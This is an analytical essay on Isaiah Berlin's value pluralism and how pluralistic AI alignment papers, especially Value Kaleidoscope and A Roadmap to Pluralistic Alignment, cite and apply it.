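# How research on pluralistic AI alignment uses Isaiah Berlin

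## What did Isaiah Berlin claim about values, and what is pluralistic alignment?

Pluralistic alignment is research on making AI systems represent or serve many values and perspectives instead of one average. It emerged in machine learning around 2023, and some of its papers cite the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Berlin's theory, value pluralism, holds that there are several basic values, which do not reduce to one and can conflict. This claim about values goes well beyond the fact that people disagree, but a paper can cite Berlin for either point.

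Isaiah Berlin (1909–97) was a British philosopher and historian of ideas who was born in Riga and spent most of his career at Oxford. His best-known work is *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture as Oxford's professor of social and political theory. The Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library calls it his most discussed and most contested text.

Berlin set out his pluralism over some forty years. The first full statement is in "The One and the Many", the closing section of the 1958 lecture (reprinted in 1969). He returned to the theme in "The Pursuit of the Ideal", an address in Turin that The New York Review of Books printed in March 1988. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* calls it his most eloquent and concentrated summary of the idea. He also discussed pluralism in letters to scholars, which his editors have posted as *More Explaining*; in *Pluralism and Liberalism*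 (1994), a reply to a critic that he wrote with the philosopher Bernard Williams; and in *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism* (1998), a section of his last essay. In these smaller texts he narrowed several statements that look stronger in the lecture and the Turin address.

### The view Berlin opposed

In his Turin address, Berlin described an assumption he had found, as a student, in nearly every major philosopher he read. Plato, the Stoics, seventeenth-century rationalists and nineteenth-century reformers all assumed that every genuine question has one true answer, that some dependable method will find it, and that the true answers fit together into a single whole. In morals, this means that people could in principle work out the perfect life, even if nobody ever does. Berlin called this outlook monism.

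Berlin said his doubts began when he read Machiavelli. Machiavelli wanted a republic like Rome's, which needed brave, proud and resourceful citizens, and he saw that Christian humility and acceptance of suffering would not produce them. Without condemning the Christian virtues, he pointed out that the two moralities were incompatible. He gave no higher standard for deciding between them and left his readers to choose. Berlin then took from two eighteenth-century thinkers, Giambattista Vico and J. G. Herder, the idea that whole cultures can live by different ultimate ends that cannot be combined.

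### Six claims about values

Berlin's own position consists of six claims. Keeping them separate helps because someone can accept the early ones without accepting the later ones.

Berlin claimed that there are many basic values, by which he meant ends that people pursue for their own sake. His usual examples include liberty, equality, justice, mercy and happiness, and he did not think any of them was a form of another. The philosopher Henry Richardson traced John Stuart Mill's defence of liberty to Mill's utilitarianism, the theory that happiness is the final measure of everything. Berlin disagreed, replying in 1988 that liberty was an independent end for Mill and that attacks on it were attacks on a basic human need, whether or not meeting that need made people happy. Berlin still thought the number of ends was finite, and wrote in the last essay that there might be 74, 122 or 26.

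Berlin also called values objective, meaning that other people, with enough imagination, can recognise them as ends that a human being might live by. A modern reader can grasp what the ancient Greeks admired, and even admire it too, without wishing to live as they did. Berlin called the limit of such understanding the human horizon. His example of something beyond it is a man who worships trees only because they are wood, not because they are sacred or stand for fertility. Nobody can see the point of such a life. When Berlin said in Turin that "There is a world of objective values," he meant values that people can understand in this way, though out of context the sentence looks like a belief in moral facts that exist whether or not anyone cares about them.

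Berlin was blunter in a 1982 letter to the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh. He wrote that values are not "out there", that he was not "an objective realist about values", and that values are real only as things that people choose or could imagine choosing. In 1991 he told the philosopher Charles Larmore that he could not persuade himself that values were genuinely objective. Yet in the last essay he again calls values objective, because pursuing them is part of being human. These statements are not fully consistent. The reading that fits most of them is that "objective" means intelligible to human beings in general. Values in this sense are not independent of people, but they are more than individual preferences.

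Berlin claimed that values conflict, and from 1958 on he used liberty and equality as an example. Complete freedom for the powerful leaves the weak without a decent existence, or as he put it in Turin, "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs". Protecting the weak therefore means restricting the freedom of the powerful. Even a person who understands both liberty and equality perfectly cannot have all of each.

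A single person can face this conflict, such as a voter who cares about both liberty and equality, and Berlin came to treat this as the central case. Richardson had read him as chiefly concerned with individuals' differing conceptions of the good. Berlin replied that he had perhaps exaggerated if he had given that impression, and that the real problem was conflict within a society whose members share their values, or within a single person. This reply is the clearest sign that his subject was not disagreement, since people who agreed about everything that matters could still face the conflict he described.

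Berlin also did not think that every conflict between values is permanent. "Not all, only some," he told Parekh, and added that this was important. Someone who lacks the resources to become both a first-class doctor and a splendid athlete, for example, might manage it with more. Parekh had argued that liberty and equality, Berlin's standard example of a conflict, collide only because of how societies are now organised. Berlin allowed that this might be so but said he was not at all sure. He thought the conflict lay deeper, and later in the same letter he doubted that reform or revolution would remove it.

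Philosophers call values incommensurable when they have no common measure. In a 1958 lecture, Berlin wrote that human goals are many and "not all of them commensurable". He argued that assuming one scale can grade them all reduces moral decision to a calculation that could be done on a slide rule. He did not explain the idea much further in the lecture, and commentators have argued over what he meant.

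The clearest definition of Berlin's position came in 1994, when he and Williams replied to the political theorist George Crowder. They accepted Crowder's description of their position but rejected what he inferred from it. The position is that there is no common currency, such as utility, into which amounts of liberty and equality can be converted and compared. There is also no other general procedure that settles every conflict between values. This rules out a lexical priority rule, which would decide each case by liberty alone and turn to equality only to break ties. Because the position concerns only general scales and rules, it does not imply that people have no way to decide between two particular options.

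Berlin held that choosing between such values involves a real loss, even when the choice is right. One of his deliberately ordinary examples is compulsory schooling, which he said certainly curbs freedom, though for a good reason. With Parekh he discussed a much harder case, insisting that a law that stops a man from committing murder takes some liberty from him, and that society ought to take it. He refused to avoid this odd-sounding result by defining liberty as the freedom to act rightly, because that definition hides the would-be murderer's loss. In Turin he said only that every choice "may" bring an irreparable loss, which leaves open how often the loss is grave.

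The sixth claim is that a perfect society, one which fully realises all genuine values, is "conceptually incoherent" and not merely hard to reach. Full liberty includes the liberty of the strong to use their strength, which full equality rules out, so no possible society could have "full liberty together with full equality", however rich or wise its members. Berlin argued in Turin that if liberty and equality harmonised in a perfect world, the words would not mean what they mean to us.

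A determined utopian could accept that answer and say that the present understanding of liberty is mistaken. Berlin did not really have a proof against this, so he appealed to experience. He argued in 1958 that ordinary life presents people with choices between equally ultimate ends and gives them no reason to believe in a hidden harmony. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he based pluralism on this empirical ground but also called it a necessary truth. He insisted on pluralism partly because of the political stakes. If people believe that a final solution exists, almost any sacrifice for it seems justified, and Berlin blamed this belief, more than any other, for the slaughter of individuals in the name of great historical ideals.

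### Why he thought pluralism was not relativism

Relativism is the view that values are valid only relative to a culture or a person. The historian Arnaldo Momigliano, a friend of Berlin's, had found it in Vico and Herder, and Berlin said in the Turin address that Momigliano was wrong. According to Berlin, a relativist treats values as matters of taste, so that if one person prefers coffee and another prefers champagne, there is no more to be said. In the last essay, Berlin gave a more extreme example of a speaker who likes kindness as he likes milk in his coffee, and who notes that others prefer concentration camps.

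Berlin thought that all human beings share some values, and that this common ground lets them understand values they do not share. Once they understand a way of life, they can still argue with it or condemn it. He told Parekh that the Nazis were not mad, and that their choices were intelligible because they followed from false beliefs about "sub-men", but were still odious. He was willing to go to war over such things. He also listed practices on which there is no justification for compromise, among them slavery, ritual murder and torture for pleasure or profit.

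Pluralism also differs from relativism because relativism removes conflicts between values, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the political theorist Steven Lukes. If liberty binds only the people who believe in it, and equality binds only the people who believe in equality, each group can follow its own value without conflict. For a pluralist, both values can bind the same person at the same time, which makes choosing between them painful.

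Scholars still dispute whether Berlin's distinction holds, partly because of his standard for condemning others. Berlin wrote to Parekh that he could "objectively" denounce an outlook only on the ground that it offended against the basic values that people must share to form a society. This standard has a human origin, and Berlin offers no stronger sense of "objective" to critics who want one.

### Compromise without a formula

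Berlin still accepted trade-offs, and he used the word himself. In Turin he said that there was no clear reply to the question of what people should do if great goods collide, but he offered a fairly practical answer, which he admitted was a little dull. People can soften the collisions and balance the claims, giving liberty and equality as much weight as the concrete situation requires. They must set priorities, though these are "never final and absolute". He held that the first public duty is to avoid extremes of suffering, and he suspected that utilitarian solutions do good more often than harm.

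Crowder objected that reason cannot settle a choice between values that have no common measure, so a pluralist must fall back on personal preference. Berlin and Williams replied that he had confused two views. They thought it obviously true that reason does not require any single value to take priority in every case, but obviously false that nothing reasonable can be said about which value should take priority in a particular case. A consideration may weigh more in some circumstances than in others, and reasonable people can discuss which circumstances they are in and perhaps agree. On this view, a government can sensibly limit landowners' liberty during a famine and sensibly refuse to ban private tutoring the next year, even though the ban would also serve equality.

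They added that a fixed rule would not make these decisions more rational, since people who disagree about what matters in a case are at least as likely to disagree about the rule. They accepted that simple public rules are better for some policy questions. But they argued that no mechanical procedure can identify those questions, and that practical decision "could not in principle be made completely algorithmic".

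Berlin put less faith in reasons in his letters. He told Richardson that when a conflict has no solution, a person has to "plump" for one side. He wrote to Larmore that anyone who chooses liberty over equality ranks it higher in that context, and that the order may change with circumstances. In the end, he thought, "one chooses as one chooses". This does not flatly contradict the 1994 reply, provided that people plump only when discussion has failed to settle the matter. Berlin never said how often that happens.

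### RLHF and the three targets of pluralistic alignment

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to adapt language models to human wishes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which people mark which of two responses they prefer. A separate reward model learns to predict these choices and gives each response a single score. Developers then train the language model to maximise that score.

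That score does not record differences between people. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters prefer a reply that puts liberty first and 40 prefer one that puts equality first. The reward model fits the pooled votes, so the liberty reply scores higher, and a language model that only maximises the score will give that reply every time. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen, Moore and colleagues list Berlin among theorists of political pluralism. They object that RLHF fits an "average" preference and treats human variation as noise. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a result that, with varied raters, the usual training objective in effect ranks answers by a Borda count, that is, by their average rank. Borda counts favour consensus candidates and obscure sharp disagreement.

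Sorensen and colleagues proposed three other targets. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. Asked whether to tax large inheritances heavily, it would set out both the case from liberty and the case from equality. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. A steerably pluralistic model adopts a perspective on request, so it would answer as a libertarian or as an egalitarian. A distributionally pluralistic model matches the spread of answers in a chosen population. If 60% of Germans favour the tax, a model matched to Germans would say yes 60% of the time. Because these definitions concern answers and the people who would give them, a model could meet any of them whether or not Berlin was right about values.

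The same paper found that alignment training tends to move models away from the distributional target. It compared models' answers to multiple-choice survey questions with people's, using a distance that is zero for a perfect match. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from American answers rose from 0.36 before alignment training to 0.52 after, and almost all the other models tested moved in the same direction. Researchers still use the three targets. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) sorts current methods by them, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses RLHF itself to train a single small model to give several perspectives.

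## What would count as a faithful use of Berlin?

Someone might want a model to give several answers to a moral question because people disagree about it, or because the values at stake really conflict and have no common measure. The word "pluralism" covers both reasons, and Yumatle (2015) notes in the encyclopedia entry *Pluralism* that it can name a cultural, political or philosophical position. Judging whether a paper cites Berlin faithfully therefore starts with separating his claim about values from the fact that people disagree.

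### A claim about values and a fact about people

Charles Larmore, the philosopher to whom Berlin had written about objectivity in 1991, drew this distinction while asking what a liberal state can be based on. *Pluralism and Reasonable Disagreement* (Larmore 1994) begins with the liberal demand that political principles be justifiable to everyone they bind, because the state enforces them. Since people disagree about religion and about what gives life meaning, liberals look for a minimal morality that reasonable people can share.

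Value pluralism cannot easily serve as that shared morality, as passages collected in *Illusions of Difference* (Young, 2002), a study of Larmore's political theory, explain. Larmore defined pluralism as the conviction that the human good is "not one, but many", and that its forms do not reduce to a single basis such as pleasure or knowledge. He called this "a very controversial doctrine", and a state that founded its constitution on it would be taking sides in one of the disputes it was supposed to manage. Reasonable disagreement is the expectation that reasoning about matters of supreme importance tends to lead people to different conclusions. Larmore thought this more unsettling than pluralism, because pluralists at least agree that different ideals each have a value of their own.

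John Rawls made people's disagreement about religion, morality and philosophy central to *Political Liberalism* (1993), and called it "the fact of reasonable pluralism". Larmore thought the name misleading, though he did not think Rawls had confused this disagreement with value pluralism. Cohen (1994), in *Pluralism and Proceduralism*, a discussion of Rawls's book, calls a society morally pluralistic if it contains comprehensive moral views that conflict on at least some important claims. People with liberty of conscience and expression still reason their way to different religions and philosophies, and Rawls listed "burdens of judgment" to explain why careful people disagree so much. According to *The Burdens of Judgment and Fallibilism*, Larmore reads this list as a way for Rawls to avoid relying on value pluralism.

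Rawls was trying to fix a problem in his earlier book, *A Theory of Justice*, which assumed that the citizens of a just society would share one comprehensive doctrine. He admitted, in a passage quoted by Berger (2015) in *Genuine Value Pluralism and the Foundations of Liberalism*, that the free institutions the theory required would make this impossible. This reasoning doesn't depend on whether there is one basic value or many.

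Monists can accept Rawls's fact of reasonable pluralism. Imagine a society of believers who put salvation above everything and utilitarians who count only happiness. Each group would think the other mistaken, and both would reject Berlin's value pluralism, but they could still accept that their disagreement is reasonable and will last.

Value pluralism and disagreement are in fact independent, so all four combinations can occur:

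| | Several values at stake | One value at stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **People agree** | A dying man asks his daughter whether her brother has forgiven him. The brother has not. The whole family agrees that honesty and kindness both matter here and that she cannot fully honour both. | A town council cares only about saving lives, and every member thinks a new ambulance would save the most. |
| **People disagree** | Voters who care about both liberty and equality disagree about a heavy inheritance tax. | The council still cares only about saving lives, but half the members now favour a safer road crossing. |

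The daughter faces the kind of conflict Berlin described, even though a survey of her family would find no disagreement. A survey of the council would find an even split, but a good enough forecast could resolve it. Someone who looks only at how much people's answers differ will miss the daughter's conflict and may mistake the council's disagreement for one of the same kind.

An argument can still connect the two ideas. Berger asks why anyone should accept lasting disagreement about morals when nobody accepts it about the causes of climate change, where people try to find out who is right. Berger answers that value pluralism is true. If there are several real values that no single life can contain, people who pursue different ends may all be pursuing something worthwhile, and their disagreement is not simply a mistake to be corrected. This argument makes substantial use of the thesis and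 goes beyond observing that people differ.

### Two questions to ask of a citation

A faithful use of Berlin describes his views accurately, so it does not call him a relativist or claim that he thought every pair of values conflicts. An accurate statement can still leave out what is distinctive about his view. Saying only that values conflict does this because, as Crowder (2017) points out in *The Philosophy of History*, a monist can admit that values conflict and still hold that one correct formula resolves all the conflicts. Berlin denies that there is such a formula. Galston (2009), in *Value Pluralism and Its Critics*, holds that a moral theory is not pluralist if it reduces goods to a single measure or puts them in a comprehensive order. By that standard, an author who ranks ten values once and for all has not adopted pluralism.

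This question should not be applied too strictly, because Berlin did write about disagreement. His 1958 lecture opens with the words "If men never disagreed about the ends of life" (quoted in Martins 2015, *Pluralism v. Relativism*). Bourke (2011), in *The Politics of Incommensurability*, argues that Berlin used "pluralism" for two theories, one about goods that conflict when someone has to choose and one about whole cultures and outlooks. Berlin moved between them without saying so, and so have many of his followers. An author who says that Berlin recognised a variety of outlooks on life is therefore right. But Martins also quotes Crowder's warning that value pluralism "is not mere 'plurality of belief'", and the variety of belief is not what made Berlin's theory controversial.

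One simple way to check whether an argument needs Berlin's thesis, or only the fact that people disagree, is to replace the reference to him with an opinion poll. If an author cites Berlin to show that people hold diverse values, and concludes that a model trained on average ratings will underserve minorities, a poll would support the argument just as well, and probably better. But an author might instead cite him for the claim that liberty and equality have no common measure, and conclude that no single score could correctly rank all the trade-offs between them. A poll would not help with that argument, because a monist could accept every figure in it and reply that the right score exists but nobody has found it yet.

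A paper makes a thesis use of Berlin when it cites him for the claim that values themselves are objective, conflicting and sometimes incommensurable. It makes a disagreement use when it cites him only for the fact that people hold different values or views. These labels describe what the paper cites him for, which may not match what its argument needs. A paper can state the thesis accurately and then propose a method that responds only to disagreement, so that the thesis plays no part in the method. It is more serious when a paper establishes only that people disagree and then concludes that no common measure of their values exists, because that conclusion needs a further premise.

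A passing citation of Berlin can be harmless if the sentence is true and nothing later in the paper depends on it. Authors often name a few thinkers in an introduction to show that an idea has a history, and nobody expects a full account of each one. The citation does harm when it attributes to Berlin a view he rejected, or cites him for a conclusion his thesis does not support. It can also mislead if readers come away thinking that a method for representing many opinions has dealt with conflicts between values.

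### How far does incommensurability reach?

Some of what looks like misreading is really one side of a dispute among Berlin's interpreters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three readings of incommensurability:

- **Weak:** values cannot be ranked by quantity, but they still fall into one qualitative hierarchy that holds in every case.
- **Moderate:** there is no ultimate scale or principle for measuring values, though people can still judge between them case by case.
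- **Radical:** values cannot be compared at all, so a choice between them comes down to personal preference or an arbitrary leap.

Berlin clearly went further than the weak reading, which says only that values have no common unit of measurement. Bourke shows how little that reading would exclude. It would rule out crude forms of utilitarianism that add up pleasure and pain, but most modern decision theory would be unaffected because it needs only an order of preference.

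The political philosopher John Gray is the best-known defender of a strong reading, on which reason cannot tell us what to choose when incommensurable values conflict. Some of Berlin's more dramatic passages make this reading hard to rule out, as do his remarks about having to "plump" for one side. But in their 1994 reply to Crowder, Berlin and Williams insisted that people can still reason about particular cases. In an earlier essay, which Berger quotes, Williams had considered the radical view that no comparison is possible, so nothing rational can be said about which side to choose. He called this "a despairing conclusion" and thought it followed only from an implausibly strong version of incommensurability.

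The 1994 reply is the best evidence of Berlin's considered view, since he signed it and wrote it to answer this charge. Serious scholars have still defended Gray's reading, so an author can follow it, but would be wrong to present it as what everyone agrees Berlin meant.

Philosophers also disagree about whether incommensurability exists. Berger describes Joseph Raz's version of one of the main arguments for it, in which someone is choosing between careers in music and law. If the two were equal, slightly better prospects in law should make law the better choice. Often they do not, which suggests that the careers were never equal, even though neither was better. Raz took this to show that they are incommensurable. Ruth Chang replied that such options can be "on a par", a fourth way of comparing them besides better, worse and equal.

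Peter Railton, another philosopher whom Berger discusses, accepts several intrinsic goods, including happiness, knowledge and autonomy, but gives each a weight and judges actions by the weighted sum. Berger counts this as value pluralism without incommensurability. It would not be pluralism on Galston's definition, because a weighted sum ranks every combination of goods. An AI researcher who adds up weighted values can therefore cite Railton's view, which is a respectable philosophical position, but not Berlin's.

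Readers can also disagree about what Berlin means by "objective". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two plausible accounts. Values may be objective because it is a fact about people that they hold them, or because human nature makes certain things good for human beings. According to the encyclopedia, the second account gives Berlin a firmer basis for universal values, but both are fair readings of him.

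### Does pluralism support liberalism?

An author might argue that because values are plural, each user should be free to choose the values a model follows. That argument assumes that Berlin's pluralism supports his liberalism, which has long been disputed. In an interview with Ambrosi (2007), in *Berlin, liberalism in the face of diversity*, Crowder said the difficulty is that liberals give individual liberty and toleration a general priority over other values, while pluralism seems to rule out any general ranking.

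Berlin's own argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, starts from the claim that people have to choose when real values conflict, and that there may be no single right choice. This removes one common excuse for coercion, that people left to themselves will choose wrongly. Berlin also assumed that making such choices for oneself is central to being a moral agent, which the encyclopedia notes does not strictly follow from pluralism. It says that he saw a natural affinity between pluralism and liberalism, although he sometimes came close to claiming that one entails the other.

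Gray concluded that pluralism is true and undermines liberalism, so liberals should give up their claim to universal authority. Crowder, also a sceptic in 1994, examined six values that might link pluralism to liberalism, including tolerance, diversity and personal autonomy, and found that none of them did. Berlin and Williams also rejected the argument from tolerance, but they did not accept his general objection that each of these values is only one among many. They replied that a value can support liberalism without being supreme, as long as its claims are stronger than those of the values on the illiberal side. They added that anyone can ask "why not the illiberal option?", and that pluralists need not find the question harder to answer than others do.

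Crowder later changed his mind and argued in *Value Pluralism and Communitarianism* that pluralism favours personal autonomy, against theorists who thought it favoured communal authority. More recently, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he has held that pluralism justifies liberalism only under the historical conditions of modernity. Galston also links pluralism to liberalism, arguing that if goods are many and incommensurable, there is a presumption in favour of letting people live as they choose, provided they do not harm others in certain ways.

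Richard Arneson, in *Value pluralism does not support liberalism*, argues against Galston that value pluralism creates no presumption in favour of liberty. If a life of prayer and a life of political activism are both good and nobody can rank them, a ruler who assigned people to one or the other would not be choosing a worse life for anyone. To object to the ruler, a liberal has to add that choosing for oneself matters. Arneson therefore seems right that pluralism alone is not enough. Galston's and Crowder's positions remain defensible, and they offer a precedent for arguing from plural values to user choice, but the argument needs that extra premise about choice.

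### The sample of AI papers

The AI papers examined here came from searches, not from a full count of research on pluralistic alignment. They can show that some authors use Berlin in a particular way, and how accurately, but not what share of the field does so. Searches also tend to find papers that mention Berlin prominently. They can easily miss a paper that cites him once in a long list of references, or one that takes the idea of incommensurability from Raz or Williams and never mentions Berlin. If the searches found no careful use of his thesis in some area of the research, that would be only weak evidence that none exists.

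## How do the two founding papers use Berlin?

Two papers with the same first author, Taylor Sorensen of the University of Washington, gave research on pluralistic alignment much of its vocabulary. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compiled a large dataset of human values and trained a model on it. A few months later, *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defined the Overton, steerable and distributional targets. Only the *Roadmap* cites Berlin, though *Value Kaleidoscope* deals more directly with the conflicts between values that he wrote about.

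### ValuePrism and Kaleido

Models trained on pooled judgments learn the average answer but not the considerations against it. Sorensen and colleagues wanted a model that would give those considerations for any act someone describes.

The researchers took their situations from the demo website of Delphi, an earlier system that judged whether actions were good or bad. Visitors had typed in 1.3 million entries, which the researchers filtered down to 31,000. Some are ordinary, such as calling your dad on his birthday. The largest group, with 732 entries, concerns stealing bread to relieve hunger.

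For each situation, they asked GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, to list any values, rights and duties that people might think relevant, including ones that oppose each other. GPT-4 also explained each entry in a sentence or so and labelled it as supporting the act, opposing it, or possibly doing either. This produced ValuePrism, a dataset of 218,000 entries, about seven per situation. Generating it cost a little over $1,000.

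One of the situations is driving 50 mph over the speed limit to get one's wife to a hospital. GPT-4 listed her well-being as a value in favour of doing so, and safety and respect for the law as values against. It also listed opposing duties to protect one's family and to obey the law. These values and duties conflict for a single driver, whether or not other people would decide differently, and Berlin treated such conflict within one person as central. The researchers define values as intrinsic goods or ideals that people pursue or cherish, which is close to Berlin's idea of ends that people pursue for their own sake.

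The researchers then trained an open model, Kaleido, on ValuePrism. Given a situation, Kaleido can generate a value, right or duty, estimate whether it is relevant, classify it as supporting or opposing the act, and explain the connection. To make a list, the system generates 100 candidates and discards any that are irrelevant or repetitive. When crowdworkers compared lists for 200 test situations, the largest Kaleido model beat GPT-4 58% of the time.

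Kaleido also learned from GPT-4 which values are relevant to a situation. In training, a value counted as relevant if GPT-4 had produced it for that situation, and as irrelevant if it came from a different one. Kaleido's relevance scores correlated only weakly with people's judgments (0.25 to 0.31). The model has therefore learned GPT-4's account of what people value, and the evidence for the quality of that account comes from the human studies.

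### Whose values are in the data?

In a quality check, three crowdworkers rated each entry for a tenth of the situations. To be rated good, an entry had to be relevant, coherent and something another person could find reasonable, but the rater did not have to agree with it. All three rated 91% of the entries good and accepted 87% of the labels for support or opposition.

That instruction happens to resemble Berlin's test of objectivity, which was whether other people can understand a value. The 91% is evidence that most of GPT-4's entries meet this test, though quickly rating a one-sentence explanation is a much weaker test than the imaginative effort Berlin had in mind. The figure does not show how many people hold the values or whether the list is complete.

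The researchers looked at those questions in a separate survey of 613 people in the United States, and tried to recruit from marginalised groups. Participants gave 31,000 responses to 683 entries from 100 situations. They said whether they agreed with each entry and whether the list left out an opinion or perspective they held. On average they agreed 81% of the time and reported a missing perspective 30% of the time.

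The survey's 30% figure is hard to square with one of the paper's main claims, that people struggled to think of anything GPT-4 had missed. That claim comes from the quality check, where crowdworkers suggested a missing item only 0.35% of the time. But they were mainly rating what was already on the page, and suggestions were optional, while the survey asked everyone directly. The survey figure is also imperfect, because many people wrote only "Yes" or gave an answer that was not clearly a value, right or duty. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that some perspectives do not fit into their framework, which they consider a weakness. The true rate of omission is probably between the two figures, but we can't tell where from these studies.

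The researchers also compared groups by age, gender, race, politics, sexual orientation, religion, religiosity and education. Two of their 32 statistical tests gave results below the usual 5% threshold. Men were more likely than others to report a missing perspective, and straight people were less likely. With 32 tests, one or two such results should appear by chance even if the groups do not differ, and neither was significant after a correction for the number of tests.

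This does not show that the dataset represents all groups equally well, partly because many of the groups were tiny. The published breakdown includes 14 people aged 65 or older, three Hindus and two Muslims. Bisexual participants, of whom there were only 35, reported a missing perspective 57% of the time, compared with 29% for straight participants. That difference might be noise, and it would take a much larger survey to find out.

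Average agreement can also hide disagreement about particular values. Liberals agreed with 83% of the entries they saw and conservatives with 80%. But one entry was a duty to protect life by giving food and shelter to a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851, and 16 of 17 liberals accepted it, compared with 7 of 17 conservatives. Another was that giving people things for free may undermine personal responsibility, which 8 of 9 conservatives accepted, compared with 4 of 16 liberals. The researchers chose these entries for their unusually large gaps, so some may be flukes. Still, two groups can have the same average while accepting different entries, and *Value Kaleidoscope* begins by objecting to averages for much the same reason.

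Most of the Americans surveyed accepted most of what GPT-4 wrote, but the survey does not show whether people in other countries would. The researchers say in ValuePrism's documentation that they do not believe the dataset is necessarily a comprehensive set of representative human values.

### Two definitions of value pluralism

The abstract of *Value Kaleidoscope* defines value pluralism as the view that "multiple correct values may be held in tension with one another". Its example is lying to a friend to protect their feelings, where honesty conflicts with friendship. Both values are correct, so nobody can dismiss either as a matter of taste. Berlin might have hesitated over "correct", since he denied in a letter to Parekh that values are "out there". Otherwise the definition captures two of his main claims, that several values make real demands on people and that these demands can conflict.

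The introduction instead begins by observing that two people in the same situation may decide differently because they value different things, or value the same things to different degrees. Sorensen and colleagues then use the term "value pluralism" for the idea that different values can lead to "potentially equally valid" decisions. They cite, among other works, a study of how adolescents make decisions and a survey of Russian and Finnish university students. Such studies can show that people's values differ and affect what they do, but not that their decisions are equally valid.

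Berlin and Williams held that people can reason about particular cases, so Berlin did not think opposing decisions are always equally valid. The word "potentially" leaves room for this, but it also makes the definition too loose to identify his view. A relativist could accept the definition, and so could a utilitarian who thinks two different choices sometimes produce equal happiness.

The paper's next formulation mixes the two ideas by saying that different "views" cannot be reduced to one "supervalue". It would make more sense to say this of values. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) makes the same distinction: moral pluralism is "not about different value systems or viewpoints, but about different values". When Sorensen and colleagues set out their framework, they correctly state the philosophical position as a claim about values.

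Both definitions affect the research. ValuePrism follows the definition in the abstract, because it lists conflicting values within a single situation without identifying who holds them. The survey examines whose views are on the list, which follows the definition in the introduction.

One experiment connects the two by testing whether Kaleido's uncertainty can identify hard or controversial cases. Kaleido's overall verdict on an act becomes less certain when the values on its list conflict. The researchers used 1,367 moral scenarios that another team had sorted into clear and ambiguous ones, and a collection of social norms with estimates of how many people would agree with each. Kaleido's verdicts were less certain for the ambiguous scenarios and the controversial norms.

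The result suggests that people often disagree where values conflict, as Berlin would have expected. But in the experiment, conflict between values serves mainly as a sign of ambiguity or disagreement. A conflict that everyone recognises and resolves in the same way would look like a false alarm, although Berlin would still have thought that something was lost.

### Where the philosophy came from

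For the philosophical view, *Value Kaleidoscope* cites Bernard Williams, Charles Larmore, John Kekes, Michael Stocker, Ruth Chang and Jonathan Dancy. Williams was Berlin's co-author in 1994, but Berlin himself is not on the list. This is odd, since writers on pluralism often treat him as its classic source.

The paper's six names probably come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on value pluralism, which the paper cites. The entry's 2023 revision lists philosophers who think that values are plural at the most basic level. Five of the six names are on that list, four of them with the same publication dates, and Chang appears elsewhere in the entry. The paper also uses the entry's word "supervalue" and refers to the same psychological study. Dancy is not on the list in the 2011 version, which suggests that the researchers used the 2023 revision, published a few months before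 their paper.

Berlin is not on the list in either version. The 2023 revision names him near the beginning, but under political pluralism, which it describes as a view about how far governments may restrict people's freedom to act on their values and then sets aside. A reader looking for sources on moral pluralism could easily follow the entry and leave Berlin out. This evidence is circumstantial, and the researchers may have had other reasons for omitting him.

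Sorensen and colleagues also distinguish value pluralism from two views that people often confuse with it. They describe political pluralism as the view that diversity benefits a democratic society and that diverse groups should share power. They describe relativism as the view that no moral system is more correct than another. Berlin would have especially welcomed the second distinction, because he spent years denying that he was a relativist.

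They supported this with a small test of whether Kaleido would invent a case for ten plainly bad acts, including genocide and neglecting one's child, or against ten plainly good ones. It did neither. With only 20 easy examples, the evidence is limited, as the researchers acknowledge. But the test shows that they did not want a model that finds a case for every act, and Berlin also listed practices on which he would not compromise.

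They decline to take "a hard stance" on any of these positions, however, and say only that value pluralism inspired their work. Their method does not require them to take one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes foundational pluralism, the view that values are plural at the most basic level, from a weaker view that people choose among many values that all derive from one. Almost everyone, including monists, accepts that many different things have value.

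A utilitarian could therefore use ValuePrism without changing any of her views. In the hospital case, she could treat the wife's well-being, public safety and respect for the law as three things that affect total happiness, and use the list to remember what to count. *Value Kaleidoscope* describes the kind of conflict that interested Berlin, but it does not depend on his claim that no single measure can resolve all such conflicts.

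### The *Roadmap*'s one citation

The *Roadmap* gives five arguments for making AI systems pluralistic. First, users need to customise their systems. Second, treating human variation as information has technical benefits. Third, a general-purpose system needs testing against more than one objective. Fourth, many modern societies consider it good in itself to accept competing values and perspectives. Fifth, AI should reflect human diversity, and exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation.

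Sorensen and colleagues cite Berlin once, to support the argument about modern societies. They write that theorists have "extolled the benefits" of several kinds of pluralism. They cite "Two Concepts of Liberty" for political pluralism, along with Alexis de Tocqueville's *Democracy in America* and Rawls's *Political Liberalism*. They cite Thomas Nagel, Kekes and Joseph Raz, not Berlin, for moral and value pluralism. Kekes is the only philosopher both papers cite for value pluralism.

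Putting Berlin under politics is defensible, since most of the lecture is about two ideas of political freedom. Negative liberty is the absence of interference by others, and positive liberty is being one's own master. Berlin argued that rulers had often used the ideal of self-mastery to justify coercion. At the end he recommended pluralism, with the negative liberty he thought it entailed, as a "truer and more humane ideal" than the goals of those who pursue self-mastery through authoritarian structures. This is a kind of political pluralism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts him in the same category.

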